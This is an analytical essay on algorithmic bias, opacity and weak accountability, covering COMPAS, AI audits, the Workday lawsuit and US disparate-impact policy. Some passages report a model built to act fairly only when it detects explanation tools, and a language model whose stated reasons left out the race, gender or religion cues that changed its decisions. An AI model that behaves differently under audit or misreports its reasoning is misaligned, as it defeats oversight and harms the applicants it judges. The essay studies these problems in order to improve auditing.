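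The deployer may not have enough decisions either. Suppose an employer has 1,000 applicants a year, 50 of them from a minority. Because the majority group is so large, the test needs only about 200 minority applicants, but collecting that many takes four years, and the vendor may have replaced the model by then. Zuiderveen Borgesius warns that indirect discrimination (the European term for disparate impact) can stay hidden from both the organisation and the victim.

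An auditor who can query the system directly needs far fewer cases, because she can submit the same application twice and change only the name. Suppose the change flips 12% of decisions, 11% against the disadvantaged group and 1% in its favour. The gap is still ten points, but 92 pairs are enough to detect it. However, this test detects only the effect of the name. If the lender marks down applicants from a postcode where most of the group lives, swapping names won't reveal the resulting disparity.

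### A secret formula in court

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also been the driver in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from one to ten. COMPAS rated him high-risk on all three of its scales. The judge cited the scores, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, when ruling out probation.

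Northpointe, which sells COMPAS, treats the way the tool weighs its factors as a trade secret. Loomis argued that he had a right to be sentenced on accurate information and could not check a score without knowing how Northpointe had calculated it. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected this argument in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). The court reasoned that Loomis had seen the same report as the judge and could have corrected any mistakes in its list of 21 questions and answers, which included his number of previous arrests (12).

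Loomis could check the inputs for errors, such as a wrong number of arrests, but not whether COMPAS gave arrests too much weight. The tool compared him with a national sample, and nobody had completed a validation study in Wisconsin, so he couldn't tell how well it worked there either. The judges knew little more. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the court had repeatedly asked the lawyers on both sides how COMPAS worked, and "few answers were available". The court had also turned down Northpointe's request to file a brief, over her dissent.

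The secrecy may not have affected Loomis's sentence, since the trial judge said he would have imposed the same one without the scores. The formula may also have had little value as a trade secret. Abrahamson cites a 2014 study by Sheldon Zhang and colleagues in which a model using only gender, age, age at first arrest and number of previous arrests predicted arrests as well as COMPAS did.

Publishing the formula would not have settled whether COMPAS was biased, either. The best-known evidence of racial bias came from ProPublica, a news organisation that did not have the formula. It compared the scores of about 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with whether they later reoffended. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have had a higher-risk score. Northpointe disputes the analysis, but both sides at least had data to argue about.

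### What auditors can see

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several levels of access for auditors. With black-box access, an auditor can only submit inputs and look at the outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor examine the model's inner workings. "Outside-the-box" access covers information such as training data, documentation, deployment details and the company's own test results. As of early 2024, outside audits of the most advanced AI systems had mostly been black-box.

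*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls black-box access the minimum for an informative audit. It argues that AI systems suit black-box testing because auditors can query them repeatedly and the answers are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. "Guaranteed" seems too strong, because, as Casper and colleagues point out, a developer who knows the tests can change the system's behaviour on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw. Even with an honest developer, auditors can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs, so the results depend on which ones they choose.

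In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked language models whether to interview job applicants, using real résumés and varying the applicants' apparent race and gender. In a simple test like those in earlier studies, telling the models not to discriminate kept bias close to zero. When the researchers added details that a real employer might include, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, gaps in interview rates reached 12 percentage points. An auditor who had run only the simple test would have missed these gaps.

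The gaps favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. In Wilson and Caliskan's audit, other models had favoured White-associated names. An employer therefore can't rely on someone else's test to show even which groups its own system favours.

Karvonen and Marks also used white-box access to four open models to find the patterns of internal activity that distinguished applicants by race and by gender, and shifted them to a neutral midpoint. Gaps in interview rates fell below 2.5 points in every test and usually below one. The models' scores on a test of general knowledge fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 points.

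In an audit of a lender or an employer, outside-the-box information, such as records of who applied, when staff overruled the software and who later repaid, may matter more than the model's inner workings, which don't contain those records. Companies worry that auditors will leak trade secrets. Casper and colleagues reply that other industries already manage this risk with confidentiality agreements and on-site inspections, and that software can let auditors test a model without copying it.

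Anyone can now pay to query many of the leading language models, so the public can see more than it once could. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) used this access to automate the search for bias. One language model reads 30 applications and suggests attributes that might sway a decision. The software then adds or removes each attribute in up to 2,500 applications and checks whether the decisions change. The researchers tested seven models on hiring, lending and university admissions. They again found bias in favour of minorities and women, along with biases that earlier tests had not looked for. Three models favoured loan applicants who seemed proficient in English, and two favoured a formal tone. When the researchers secretly planted 40 biases in a model, the method found 34.

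A language model is only part of an employer's hiring system. The employer also adds its own instructions and details, and in Karvonen and Marks's tests such additions were enough to create a bias. Outsiders can test the model, but they rarely see what the employer has added.

### Explanations that look fair

An organisation that won't let others inspect its system may offer explanations instead. American lenders have to give reasons when they refuse credit, and *Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI* (2022) notes that regulations justify this requirement as a way to prevent discrimination. But an explanation can be mostly accurate and still hide discrimination.

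Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for a loan, and 250 of each earn more than $50,000. The lender's model approves all 250 higher-earning men, only 175 higher-earning women, and nobody else. The lender explains that it approves people who earn more than $50,000. That rule matches 925 of the 1,000 decisions and treats men and women identically, but the real approval rates are 50% for men and 35% for women. An auditor could catch this by checking the rule separately for each sex, because it matches the decisions for every man but only 85% of women. A more careful lender could defeat that check with a rule that was also wrong about roughly 75 men, predicting approval for half of them when they were rejected and rejection for the other half when they were approved.

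In *Fairwashing* (2019), Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues named this kind of deception and automated it. Their software searches for simple lists of rules that closely match an unfair model but look much fairer. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021) describes another method, in which a company explains its model using a sample of data it has picked to look unbiased.

A model can also be built to hide its bias from auditors' tools. LIME and SHAP, two popular explanation programs, make many altered copies of an application and estimate from the model's responses how much each detail mattered. The copies often look unlike real applications. Dylan Slack and colleagues used this difference in 2020 to build a model that made unbiased decisions when it detected a copy and discriminated the rest of the time. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), the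 two programs consistently made the model look fair. The review concludes that such explanations can still be useful in an audit but cannot guarantee that a model is fair. The experiments show that a dishonest company could hide discrimination this way, but they don't measure how many companies do.

Language models can give misleading explanations without anyone intending to deceive. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the applicant's apparent race or gender changed. Its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender. In a loan test by Arcuschin and colleagues, the same model changed its decision because of one sentence about the applicant's religion. Its explanation for refusing the loan was that the applicant's debts were too large compared with their income, while its explanation for approving it was that good credit outweighed the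 same debts. Someone who read only one of these explanations would probably find it reasonable.

### The Apple Card inquiry

Opacity can also make people suspect a bias that investigators then fail to find. In November 2019, a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his limit on Apple's new credit card was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. A customer service agent could not explain the difference. One of Apple's co-founders then reported a similar gap between his limit and his wife's. Within days Goldman Sachs, the bank that set the limits, raised both women's limits to match their husbands'.

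The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) found no unlawful discrimination, either deliberate or through disparate impact. The regulator analysed data on nearly 400,000 applicants from New York, and women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. At the regulator's request, the bank also explained its decision about each person who had complained to the regulator. Couples who shared their finances often had different credit records, for instance because only one spouse's name was on the mortgage.

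The bank could have told its customers this from the start. But the law required it to explain only refusals, not the size of a credit limit, and the bank made new cardholders wait six months before they could appeal. The regulator thought better explanations could have reduced the confusion. They would not have shown whether the bank discriminated, though, because finding that out took data on hundreds of thousands of people.

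The finding does not establish that the algorithm was fair. The regulator compared women and men with the same credit characteristics, so it could not have detected bias in those characteristics. A woman who has spent 20 years helping to pay a mortgage in her husband's name may be a very safe borrower with little credit history in her own name. To detect that kind of bias, the regulator would have needed to check whether women repaid more reliably than men with similar credit files, and its report describes no such check. Even repayment data can mislead if a higher interest rate has pushed some borrowers into default. The regulator says that lawful credit scoring can perpetuate past discrimination. It also published its conclusion without the statistical estimates behind it, so the public cannot check the result.

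### Are people any easier to inspect?

Human decisions are opaque too. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argue that algorithms can make discrimination easier to prove. A recruiter may not know why she preferred one candidate, or may lie about it. Investigators can examine what an algorithm's builders told it to predict and what data they used, and run it again with different inputs. Zuiderveen Borgesius adds that algorithms should be compared with real human decisions, not with those of an imaginary person who never discriminates.

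AI systems can be easier to test for discrimination than human decision-makers. Patrick Kline's team had to send fictitious applications to real companies to measure discrimination, whereas Arcuschin and colleagues could test a model on thousands of applications without involving any employers. Zuiderveen Borgesius also describes a British medical school that, in the 1980s, used software trained on its staff's past admissions decisions. The software discriminated against women and people from immigrant backgrounds, just as the staff had. An investigator can rerun a program like that one, which isn't possible with an admissions meeting.

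Kleinberg and his colleagues acknowledge that their argument depends on rules requiring organisations to keep the relevant records and let investigators see them. Without such rules, an algorithm can be harder to question than a person. Journalists could analyse PredPol's predictions only because the company had left them on an unprotected server. In Loomis's case, the trial judge explained his reasoning in open court, but nobody there could explain how COMPAS had reached its scores.

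Some people oppose disclosure because it could help applicants game the system. This worry is reasonable for a résumé screener that rewards certain words, but less so for a score based on past arrests, which defendants can't change. Publishing error rates for each group would help auditors a great deal while giving applicants almost no way to cheat. Disclosing criteria can also lead applicants to make real improvements. After the Apple Card complaints, Goldman Sachs started a programme that told some refused applicants how to qualify, for example by paying bills on time and reducing their debts. By March 2021 more than 70,000 people had enrolled and nearly 5,000 of them had been approved for the card.

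Transparency alone may change very little. PredPol's founders published its algorithm, which let researchers simulate the feedback loop, but police departments kept using the software for years. O'Neil worries as much about a lack of accountability as about secrecy, because "nobody in particular is in charge of checking if it's right".

Under the Loomis ruling, Wisconsin judges may still consider COMPAS scores, but the report containing them must carry several warnings, including that the vendor has kept its method secret and that some studies have questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk. A judge who reads these warnings still has no way of knowing whether a Black defendant's score of eight is too high, or by how much.

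## How weak accountability leaves bias uncorrected

A known bias stays in place until an organisation acts on it. Accountability, as Bovens defines it, can force the organisation to act. It requires someone identifiable to answer for the harm, explain it to a body with power, such as a court or regulator, and face consequences if the explanation is not good enough.

All four steps have to work, so moderate weaknesses compound. Suppose a biased screening tool will cost rejected applicants $10 million in lost wages over its lifetime, and the vendor could repair it for $2 million. If each step works half the time, independently of the others, only one harm in 16 leads to a consequence. The vendor can expect to pay about $625,000 in compensation, so leaving the bias uncorrected is cheaper than repairing the tool.

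### Four barriers

*Accountability in a Computerized Society* (Helen Nissenbaum, 1996) describes four barriers that keep people from answering for harm done by computers. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Moss and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, updates them for machine learning.

She called the first barrier "many hands". An employer's résumé screener might start as one company's language model, which a vendor adapts for recruitment. The employer then adds instructions about the job, and a recruiter picks from the shortlist. If the shortlist favours one group, any of them could be at fault. If the bias appears only with the employer's additions, as in Karvonen and Marks's tests, the developer could truthfully say that its own tests had found none, and the employer that it had bought a tested product. Cooper and colleagues regard tracing such harms as a solvable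 technical problem, and suggest auditing each stage of development instead of only the finished system. These audits would miss a bias that appears only when the stages are combined, so the finished system needs testing too.

Another barrier is the habit of treating "bugs" as unavoidable. Machine learning makes this excuse more plausible, because every statistical model gets some cases wrong. If developers promise that a skin-cancer detector will be 94% accurate, and it is, they can describe each missed tumour as an expected error. The same excuse can hide bias. Suppose a hiring tool assesses 5,000 applicants from each of two groups and makes 450 mistakes in one group and 150 in the other. It is 94% accurate overall, as promised, but makes three times as many mistakes about the first group as about the second.

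People also blame the computer, which cannot be held accountable. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet for a shooting. A subtler version is to blame mathematics. Cooper and colleagues write that after ProPublica analyzed COMPAS, Northpointe attributed the racial disparity to a conflict between definitions of fairness.

That conflict is unavoidable when groups reoffend at different rates, because no imperfect score can give its ratings the same meaning in each group and also make both kinds of error equally often. Suppose 40 of 100 defendants in one group go on to reoffend, and 20 of 100 in another. In both groups, 60% of those rated high-risk reoffend and 10% of those rated low-risk do, so a rating means the same thing in either group. These rates require 60 high-risk ratings in the first group and 20 in the second. As a result, 24 of the 60 people in the first group who do not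 reoffend are rated high-risk (40%), compared with 8 of the 80 in the second (10%). But people chose which kind of equality the score would satisfy and what would happen to defendants rated high-risk, and a court can ask them to defend those choices.

The last barrier is ownership without liability. Companies claim strong property rights in their software, as Northpointe did with its trade secret in the Loomis case, but disclaim responsibility for its effects in terms of service that customers click to accept. Cooper and colleagues favour strict liability for some harms to which many people contributed. Under strict liability, the party best placed to prevent a harm compensates the victims even if nobody can show that it was careless, so there would be no need to find out which engineer or company was at fault. Victims of a biased system would still have to show that the bias existed and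 had harmed them, which is often harder.

None of these barriers is permanent. Cooper and colleagues point out that many computer scientists chose to treat unfair predictions as a fault to repair, though they could have accepted them as a normal feature of statistics.

### Why a human reviewer often does not help

Many rules rely on a person to catch a system's mistakes, but in the hiring experiments described earlier, reviewers mostly followed biased recommendations. The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found similar deference in 1999, when they asked people to monitor instruments in a simulated flight and gave some of them an automated aid that was usually right. People with the aid missed events it did not report. Some also followed its wrong advice even when fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

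People do not always defer to these systems. Police in Los Angeles seem to have spent very little time at most of the locations where PredPol predicted crime. But overruling a system can add bias as well as remove it. In a 2019 study of bail decisions in Kentucky, Alex Albright found that judges were more likely to override a lenient recommendation for a Black defendant than for a white defendant with a similar risk score.

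Even a careful and impartial reviewer judges one case at a time. She can find every refusal reasonable and still miss a gap in refusal rates between groups, which shows up only when someone compiles the totals.

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policies that call for such oversight. Green concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies require of them. He also thinks the policies can do harm, because the promise of a human check makes it easier for a government to adopt a flawed algorithm. Some rules restrict only decisions that a machine makes entirely by itself, so an agency can escape them by having an employee approve the results.

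Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm, produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, and get democratic approval before using it. The demand for evidence seems right, since an agency can run an experiment on its own reviewers quite cheaply. A fair test would also measure the decisions staff make without the algorithm, which may be worse.

A reviewer who cannot prevent mistakes can still be blamed for them. In a 2019 paper, Madeleine Clare Elish called this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's cases, which include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447, blaming the operators protected the technology and the organisations behind it. Cooper and colleagues describe a similar tactic, "the human user as scapegoat", in which a company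 says that the user misused its product. Their example is Tesla's Autopilot.

Police use of facial recognition combines deference to the software with confusion over who is to blame for its errors. In *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability*, Vagle (2026) describes the arrest of Angela Lipps at her home in Tennessee in July 2025. She faced fraud and theft charges in North Dakota, a state she had never visited, because facial recognition software had picked her out from billions of photographs. Although Lipps had proof that she was in Tennessee at the time of the fraud, she spent more than five months in jail before a judge dismissed the charges on Christmas Eve.

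The software's manufacturer said that trained officers had to corroborate any match independently. The West Fargo police admitted to "a few errors", including relying on a partner agency's use of AI. They did not know how the software had reached its result. The department has changed its AI policies, but Vagle writes that the police never apologised to Lipps for the time she spent in jail.

The manufacturer's statement fits Elish's pattern, since it assigns responsibility for any failure to the officers. In this case they deserve much of the blame, because a basic investigation would have found the alibi. The case shows that an organisation can admit a serious error and revise its policy while the person it harmed gets nothing, but one wrongful arrest is not evidence of bias between groups.

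### Mobley v. Workday

The leading American test of a vendor's liability is a lawsuit against Workday, which sells human resources software to more than 11,500 organisations. Derek Mobley, who filed it in 2023, alleges that Workday's screening tools discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He also claims that the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*, 2026).

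Workday's main defence has been that employers make the hiring decisions. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version of the complaint in January 2024 but let Mobley amend it, and in July she allowed the central claims to proceed. Federal discrimination law covers employers' agents as well as employers. Mobley alleged that employers had handed over part of the job of rejecting applicants to Workday, and his complaint included a rejection that arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. Lin reasoned that if the allegation was true, Workday could be the employers' agent, whether a person or a program did the rejecting. She dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination and his argument that Workday was an employment agency.

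The 2024 ruling partly addresses the problem of many hands, because it lets applicants sue a vendor without first working out whether the vendor or the employer was more to blame. The court did not decide whether the software was biased, because at that stage of a case a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation.

In May 2025 Lin preliminarily certified a collective action for the age claim, which let the plaintiffs notify other applicants over 40 and invite them to join. More than 15,000 have joined. The certification makes bias easier to prove, because thousands of applicants suing together can demand the records that would reveal it and share the cost of analysing them.

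Lin ruled on further claims on 22 June 2026. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that Workday had argued that California's discrimination laws did not apply to applicants outside the state seeking jobs elsewhere. Lin rejected this argument, reasoning that Workday had allegedly acted from its California headquarters. At a hearing a week earlier, she had called the argument "odd" because it seemed to expose the company to the laws of all 50 states and of countries around the world, according to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*.

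She also declined to dismiss a claim that the software screens out disabled people through proxies, such as gaps in their employment history. Illness is a common cause of such gaps, so a tool that penalises them may penalise disability without recording it. Lin dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the correct procedure for adding it.

Workday says the allegations are false. It told Reuters, in a report carried by Claims Journal, that its tools look only at job qualifications, do not make hiring decisions, and are rigorously tested for harm to protected groups. But a tool that ignores protected traits can still have a disparate impact, as Amazon discovered, so Workday's test results would be better evidence than these assurances.

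On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Judge Lin to break up the age collective and reject the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday argues that for most of the 15,000 people who joined, there is no evidence that its AI features scored them. Two companies built the three features at issue and trained them on different data, and each employer decides whether to enable them and how to configure them. The plaintiffs described the same outcomes (rejection or silence) at the 112 employers that had enabled a feature and at the nearly 500 that had not. Workday adds that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained does not include it.

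Some of these arguments are persuasive. A rejection through a Workday website does not show that AI was involved. Disparities in the pymetrics data also varied considerably between positions, which gives some support to the objection to treating all employers alike. The comparison of 112 employers with 500 is weaker. Most applicants to any employer are rejected or hear nothing, so bias would have to show up in how often this happens to each group. Missing age data makes age bias harder to prove, but it is not evidence that the tools are free of it.

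Lin has scheduled a hearing on both requests for 9 March 2027. So far she has ruled on who can sue, under which laws and on what theory. No court has decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

The claims that survived in 2024 rest on disparate impact, which does not require intent to discriminate. JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC 'disparate impact' policies* (2026) traces the doctrine to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 Supreme Court case. Congress wrote it into employment law in 1991. A plaintiff first shows that a particular practice disproportionately excludes a protected group. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business. Even if that defense succeeds, the plaintiff can win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally good alternative that does less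 harm.

This doctrine makes amplification loops especially hard to challenge, because they can run without anyone's prejudice, as the urn model of policing showed. Even knowing about a disparity does not amount to intending it. In a 1979 constitutional case about a hiring preference for veterans, the Supreme Court held that a discriminatory purpose means acting because of the effect on a group, not merely in spite of it.

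In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible and told federal agencies to give its enforcement low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment discrimination law, then told staff to close pending complaints based only on disparate impact by the end of September 2025, according to an internal memo that the Associated Press reported on that month.

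On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) went further, concluding that disparate-impact law is unconstitutional as the EEOC interprets it, including in the Uniform Guidelines, the source of the 0.8 ratio. Later that month the EEOC rescinded two documents that were nearly 40 years old. In October it announced that it had also withdrawn its 2012 guidance on arrest and conviction records. That guidance addressed a direct way that policing affects hiring, since employers will find more records for a group that police arrest more often.

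By then, a plan to rescind decades-old fair-hiring guidelines had gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. In December the EEOC voted 2–1 to stop requiring companies to report their workers' race and sex. *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (Hsu, 2026) notes that the commission had used this data for six decades to look for signs of discrimination.

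Lending regulators have moved in the same direction. In April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a rule, effective 21 July, stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover disparate impact. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* reports that another bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, removed references to disparate impact from its guidance and postponed fair-lending examinations. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) explains that the CFPB had already stopped using the doctrine and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. A credit model is unlikely to provide such evidence.

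The Transportation and Education departments rescinded disparate-impact rules in summer 2026. The Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate-impact cases in August.

Supporters of these changes say the doctrine itself causes discrimination. The Justice Department argues that the EEOC's guidelines held employers liable for unequal outcomes regardless of their likely intent, and so pushed them to take race into account. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that the Federal Trade Commission gave a similar reason and added that such cases exceed its authority.

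American law forbids adjusting test scores by race, but an employer afraid of a lawsuit may still be tempted to do so instead of fixing its screening tool. Suppose the tool passes 50 of 100 white applicants and 35 of 100 Black applicants, a ratio of 0.7. The employer could look for the part of the tool that is unrelated to the job, or it could pass five more Black applicants, which raises the ratio to 0.8 but leaves the tool unchanged. In 2003, the city of New Haven gave its firefighters a promotion exam and discarded the results because their racial disparity made it fear disparate-impact claims. The Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that discarding them was itself racial discrimination.

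Disparate-impact doctrine does not ban unequal outcomes, because an employer can keep a test that is necessary for the job. Its critics' argument is strongest where officials treat the 0.8 ratio between groups' selection rates as a target instead of a reason to investigate. When an algorithm is biased, the best response to a disparate-impact claim is usually to fix the measurement, which helps qualified people in every group.

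The retreat has met considerable opposition. The CFPB itself said that most of the roughly 64,500 comments on its lending rule opposed it, according to Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026). Former agency leaders have called the Justice Department's opinion a risk to employers, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). An employer that relaxes its checks because federal regulators have retreated can still lose in court.

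The statutes have not changed. The Justice Department's opinion leaves private lawsuits and state-law claims in place, as National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) explains. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* notes that the Fair Housing Act and many state laws still impose disparate-impact liability in lending. In May 2026, two fair-housing and fair-lending nonprofits and two consultancies sued to overturn the CFPB's rule. As of December 2026, the main change is in who enforces the law. Federal agencies can demand records and investigate on their own initiative, whereas private plaintiffs have to suspect bias before they can sue. Cases like Mobley's therefore matter more, as does Lin's ruling that California law can protect applicants in other states.

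### Does liability change conduct?

The best evidence that legal accountability can correct bias predates current software. Starting in the 1970s, discrimination lawsuits led American courts to order many city police departments to hire more Black officers. In a 2007 study, Justin McCrary estimated that these orders raised the Black share of new recruits by about 14 percentage points. But a court-ordered hiring quota is a much stronger intervention than the possibility of a lawsuit.

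In 2006 Alexandra Kalev and Frank Dobbin compared lawsuits with compliance reviews, in which federal officials inspect a contractor's employment practices. Reviews had stronger and longer-lasting effects on the diversity of managers. They argued that reviews changed a company's routines, while lawsuits only made discrimination more expensive. If the same is true of algorithms, the loss of federal supervision may matter more than the number of lawsuits, though the behavior of hiring managers in the 1970s is weak evidence about software vendors today.

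The evidence for AI systems is thin. Two of the plaintiffs challenging the CFPB's rule are private fair-lending consultancies. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026) describes their services as detecting and reducing bias in credit models. If these firms expect to lose business, they presumably believe that lenders test partly because the law exposes lenders to claims. Mondaq likewise advises lenders not to abandon disparate-impact analysis while other laws still require it. This suggests that liability encourages testing, but not that lenders then fix the bias they find.

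Liability can discourage testing. A company that measures a disparity and does nothing has created evidence that a future plaintiff could use, so its lawyers may prefer that nobody measure. A rule that protected companies from liability for biases they found and promptly repaired would reduce this problem but would leave some earlier victims without compensation.

The federal retreat on fair lending may provide better evidence. California, Massachusetts and New Jersey keep strict anti-discrimination rules for lenders, according to American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*. If approval gaps widen in states without such rules but not in those three, the difference in liability will be a likely reason. Researchers would need to allow for other differences between the states, and for banks that use one model nationwide.

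Some organisations have also known of a bias and left it uncorrected. New Scientist reported in 2019 that the British Home Office had launched an automated passport photo checker after its own research showed that people with very light or very dark skin had trouble getting a photo accepted. Officials had judged the overall performance good enough. A year later the BBC tested the checker with more than 1,000 photographs of politicians. It rejected 22% of the photos of dark-skinned women and 9% of those of light-skinned men, so publicity alone had evidently not fixed the problem. Goldman Sachs reacted much faster to the Apple Card complaints, perhaps because changing two credit limits costs almost nothing.

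British police reduced a bias in their photo-search software, then reversed the change. In 2024, government-commissioned tests found that the software they used to search custody photographs was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council told forces to accept only closer matches, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the council reversed its decision a month later, as the Guardian reported in December 2025. The forces could see what they were losing and knew where to complain, but people in the database who resembled a suspect had no way of knowing that the council was making a decision about them.

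## How bias, opacity and weak accountability strengthen one another

Showing that bias, opacity and weak accountability strengthen one another requires identifying links between them, such as a bias becoming harder to see as it grows. There are six possible links, one in each direction between each pair. A link feeds an amplification loop if it makes the bias grow faster or weakens oversight as the bias grows. Other links only let the loop continue, by leaving in place a bias that has other causes.

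### The six links

Bias can make a system more opaque by preventing the collection of evidence that would reveal it. A lender, for example, never sees whether the people it wrongly refused would have repaid, so the more people it refuses, the less it learns. Bias and opacity reinforce each other in such cases, but not in every system. An employer whose software ranks women too low still has a record of who applied, and a wide gap is easier to find in those records than a narrow one.

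Opacity can also produce bias. Suppose a benefits caseworker sees that an application has a high risk score but not why. She can't judge the reason, so she may search that file harder than others, and any small mistake she finds seems to confirm the score. If the agency retrains its model on her verdicts, this extra scrutiny reinforces the model's bias. Otherwise, she has only acted on a bias the model already had. Her managers may not understand the score either. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that obtained Rotterdam's welfare risk model after months of negotiation, writes that some agencies deploy such systems without necessarily understanding them.

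Opacity weakens accountability because people cannot bring a claim about a bias they cannot see. In European law, as Zuiderveen Borgesius explains, someone who alleges indirect discrimination must first show that a neutral-looking practice disproportionately affects a protected group. A single refused applicant rarely has the data to show this. The lack of a claim lets the loop continue but does not drive it, because the claim is missing whether the bias is growing or shrinking.

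Weak accountability in turn makes systems more opaque. Keeping records costs money, and an agency that never has to explain itself has little reason to log how it trained a model or when staff overruled it. Opacity and weak accountability then reinforce each other, because claims against agencies fail for lack of records, and without successful claims agencies feel little pressure to keep any. Missing logs do not make a bias any larger, but this cycle can still weaken oversight.

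The people a biased system harms are often the ones best placed to expose it, but a bad score can damage their credibility. Someone flagged for fraud, for example, has to complain as a suspected fraudster. The more members of a group the system wrongly flags, the less officials may believe that group's complaints, which would weaken accountability and let the bias continue. Matias and Wright describe a related case from Chicago. Wilmer Catalan-Ramirez, who had no criminal record, was injured in a drive-by shooting in his neighbourhood. The police then listed him as a risk on their Strategic Subject List without his knowledge. In March 2017, immigration agents tackled him at home and detained him.

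Finally, weak accountability leaves bias uncorrected. Usually this only lets the loop continue, but it can strengthen the loop if an organisation gains from its own mistakes. An agency with a target for recovered money and no penalty for false accusations has a reason to keep flagging whoever is easiest to accuse.

Most of these links allow a bias to persist but do not increase it, so the claim that bias, opacity and weak accountability strengthen one another depends largely on the two links that start with bias.

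### An illustrative model

A simple model shows how much the links could matter. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Each cycle multiplies the gap between two groups by

(1 + a)(1 − pqr)

Here *a* is the amplification, *p* the chance that someone detects the gap, *q* the chance that someone then has to act, and *r* the share of the gap that a repair removes. The whole expression is the multiplier *k*. With *a* = 0.10, the gap grows by 10% a cycle if nobody repairs anything. With *r* = 0.8, ten cycles give these results:

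| Chance of detection (*p*) | Chance that someone must act (*q*) | Multiplier per cycle | Gap after ten cycles, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.880 | 0.28 times |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.065 | 1.87 times |
| 1 | 0.05 | 1.056 | 1.72 times |

In the last row, detection is certain but achieves very little because almost nobody has to respond. A 5% chance of detection with certain action also gives 1.72, since *p* and *q* matter only through their product. The gap shrinks on average only if *pqr* exceeds *a*/(1 + *a*), which is 1/11 here. If *p* and *q* are equal, both must be above about 34%.

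The results are averages over many systems. With *p* and *q* at 0.2, about two-thirds of systems get no repair in ten cycles, and their gaps grow 2.6-fold.

So far the parts combine without influencing one another, because *p* and *q* stay the same whatever happens to the gap. Now suppose that the bias hides its own evidence. Let *g* be the gap in percentage points and let *p* = 2.5/*g*, so that the chance of detection is 25% for a gap of 10 points and 12.5% for a gap of 20. Keep *q* at 0.5. Repairs then remove an average of (2.5/*g*) × 0.5 × 0.8 × *g* = 1 point per cycle, however large the gap is, and the remainder grows by 10%:

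new gap = 1.1 × (g − 1)

A gap of exactly 11 points stays the same. If the gap changes by the average amount each cycle, one that starts at 10 points falls to 8.4 after ten cycles and 4.3 after twenty, while one that starts at 12 points rises to 13.6 and then 17.7. The gaps at two lenders with the same software, auditors and laws can therefore move in opposite directions because one lender began with slightly more bias.

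This tipping point also means that a single repair can have a lasting effect. If a repair reduces the gap from 12 points to 10, ordinary oversight can then close the rest, whereas with a constant *k* above 1 the same repair would only delay the gap's growth.

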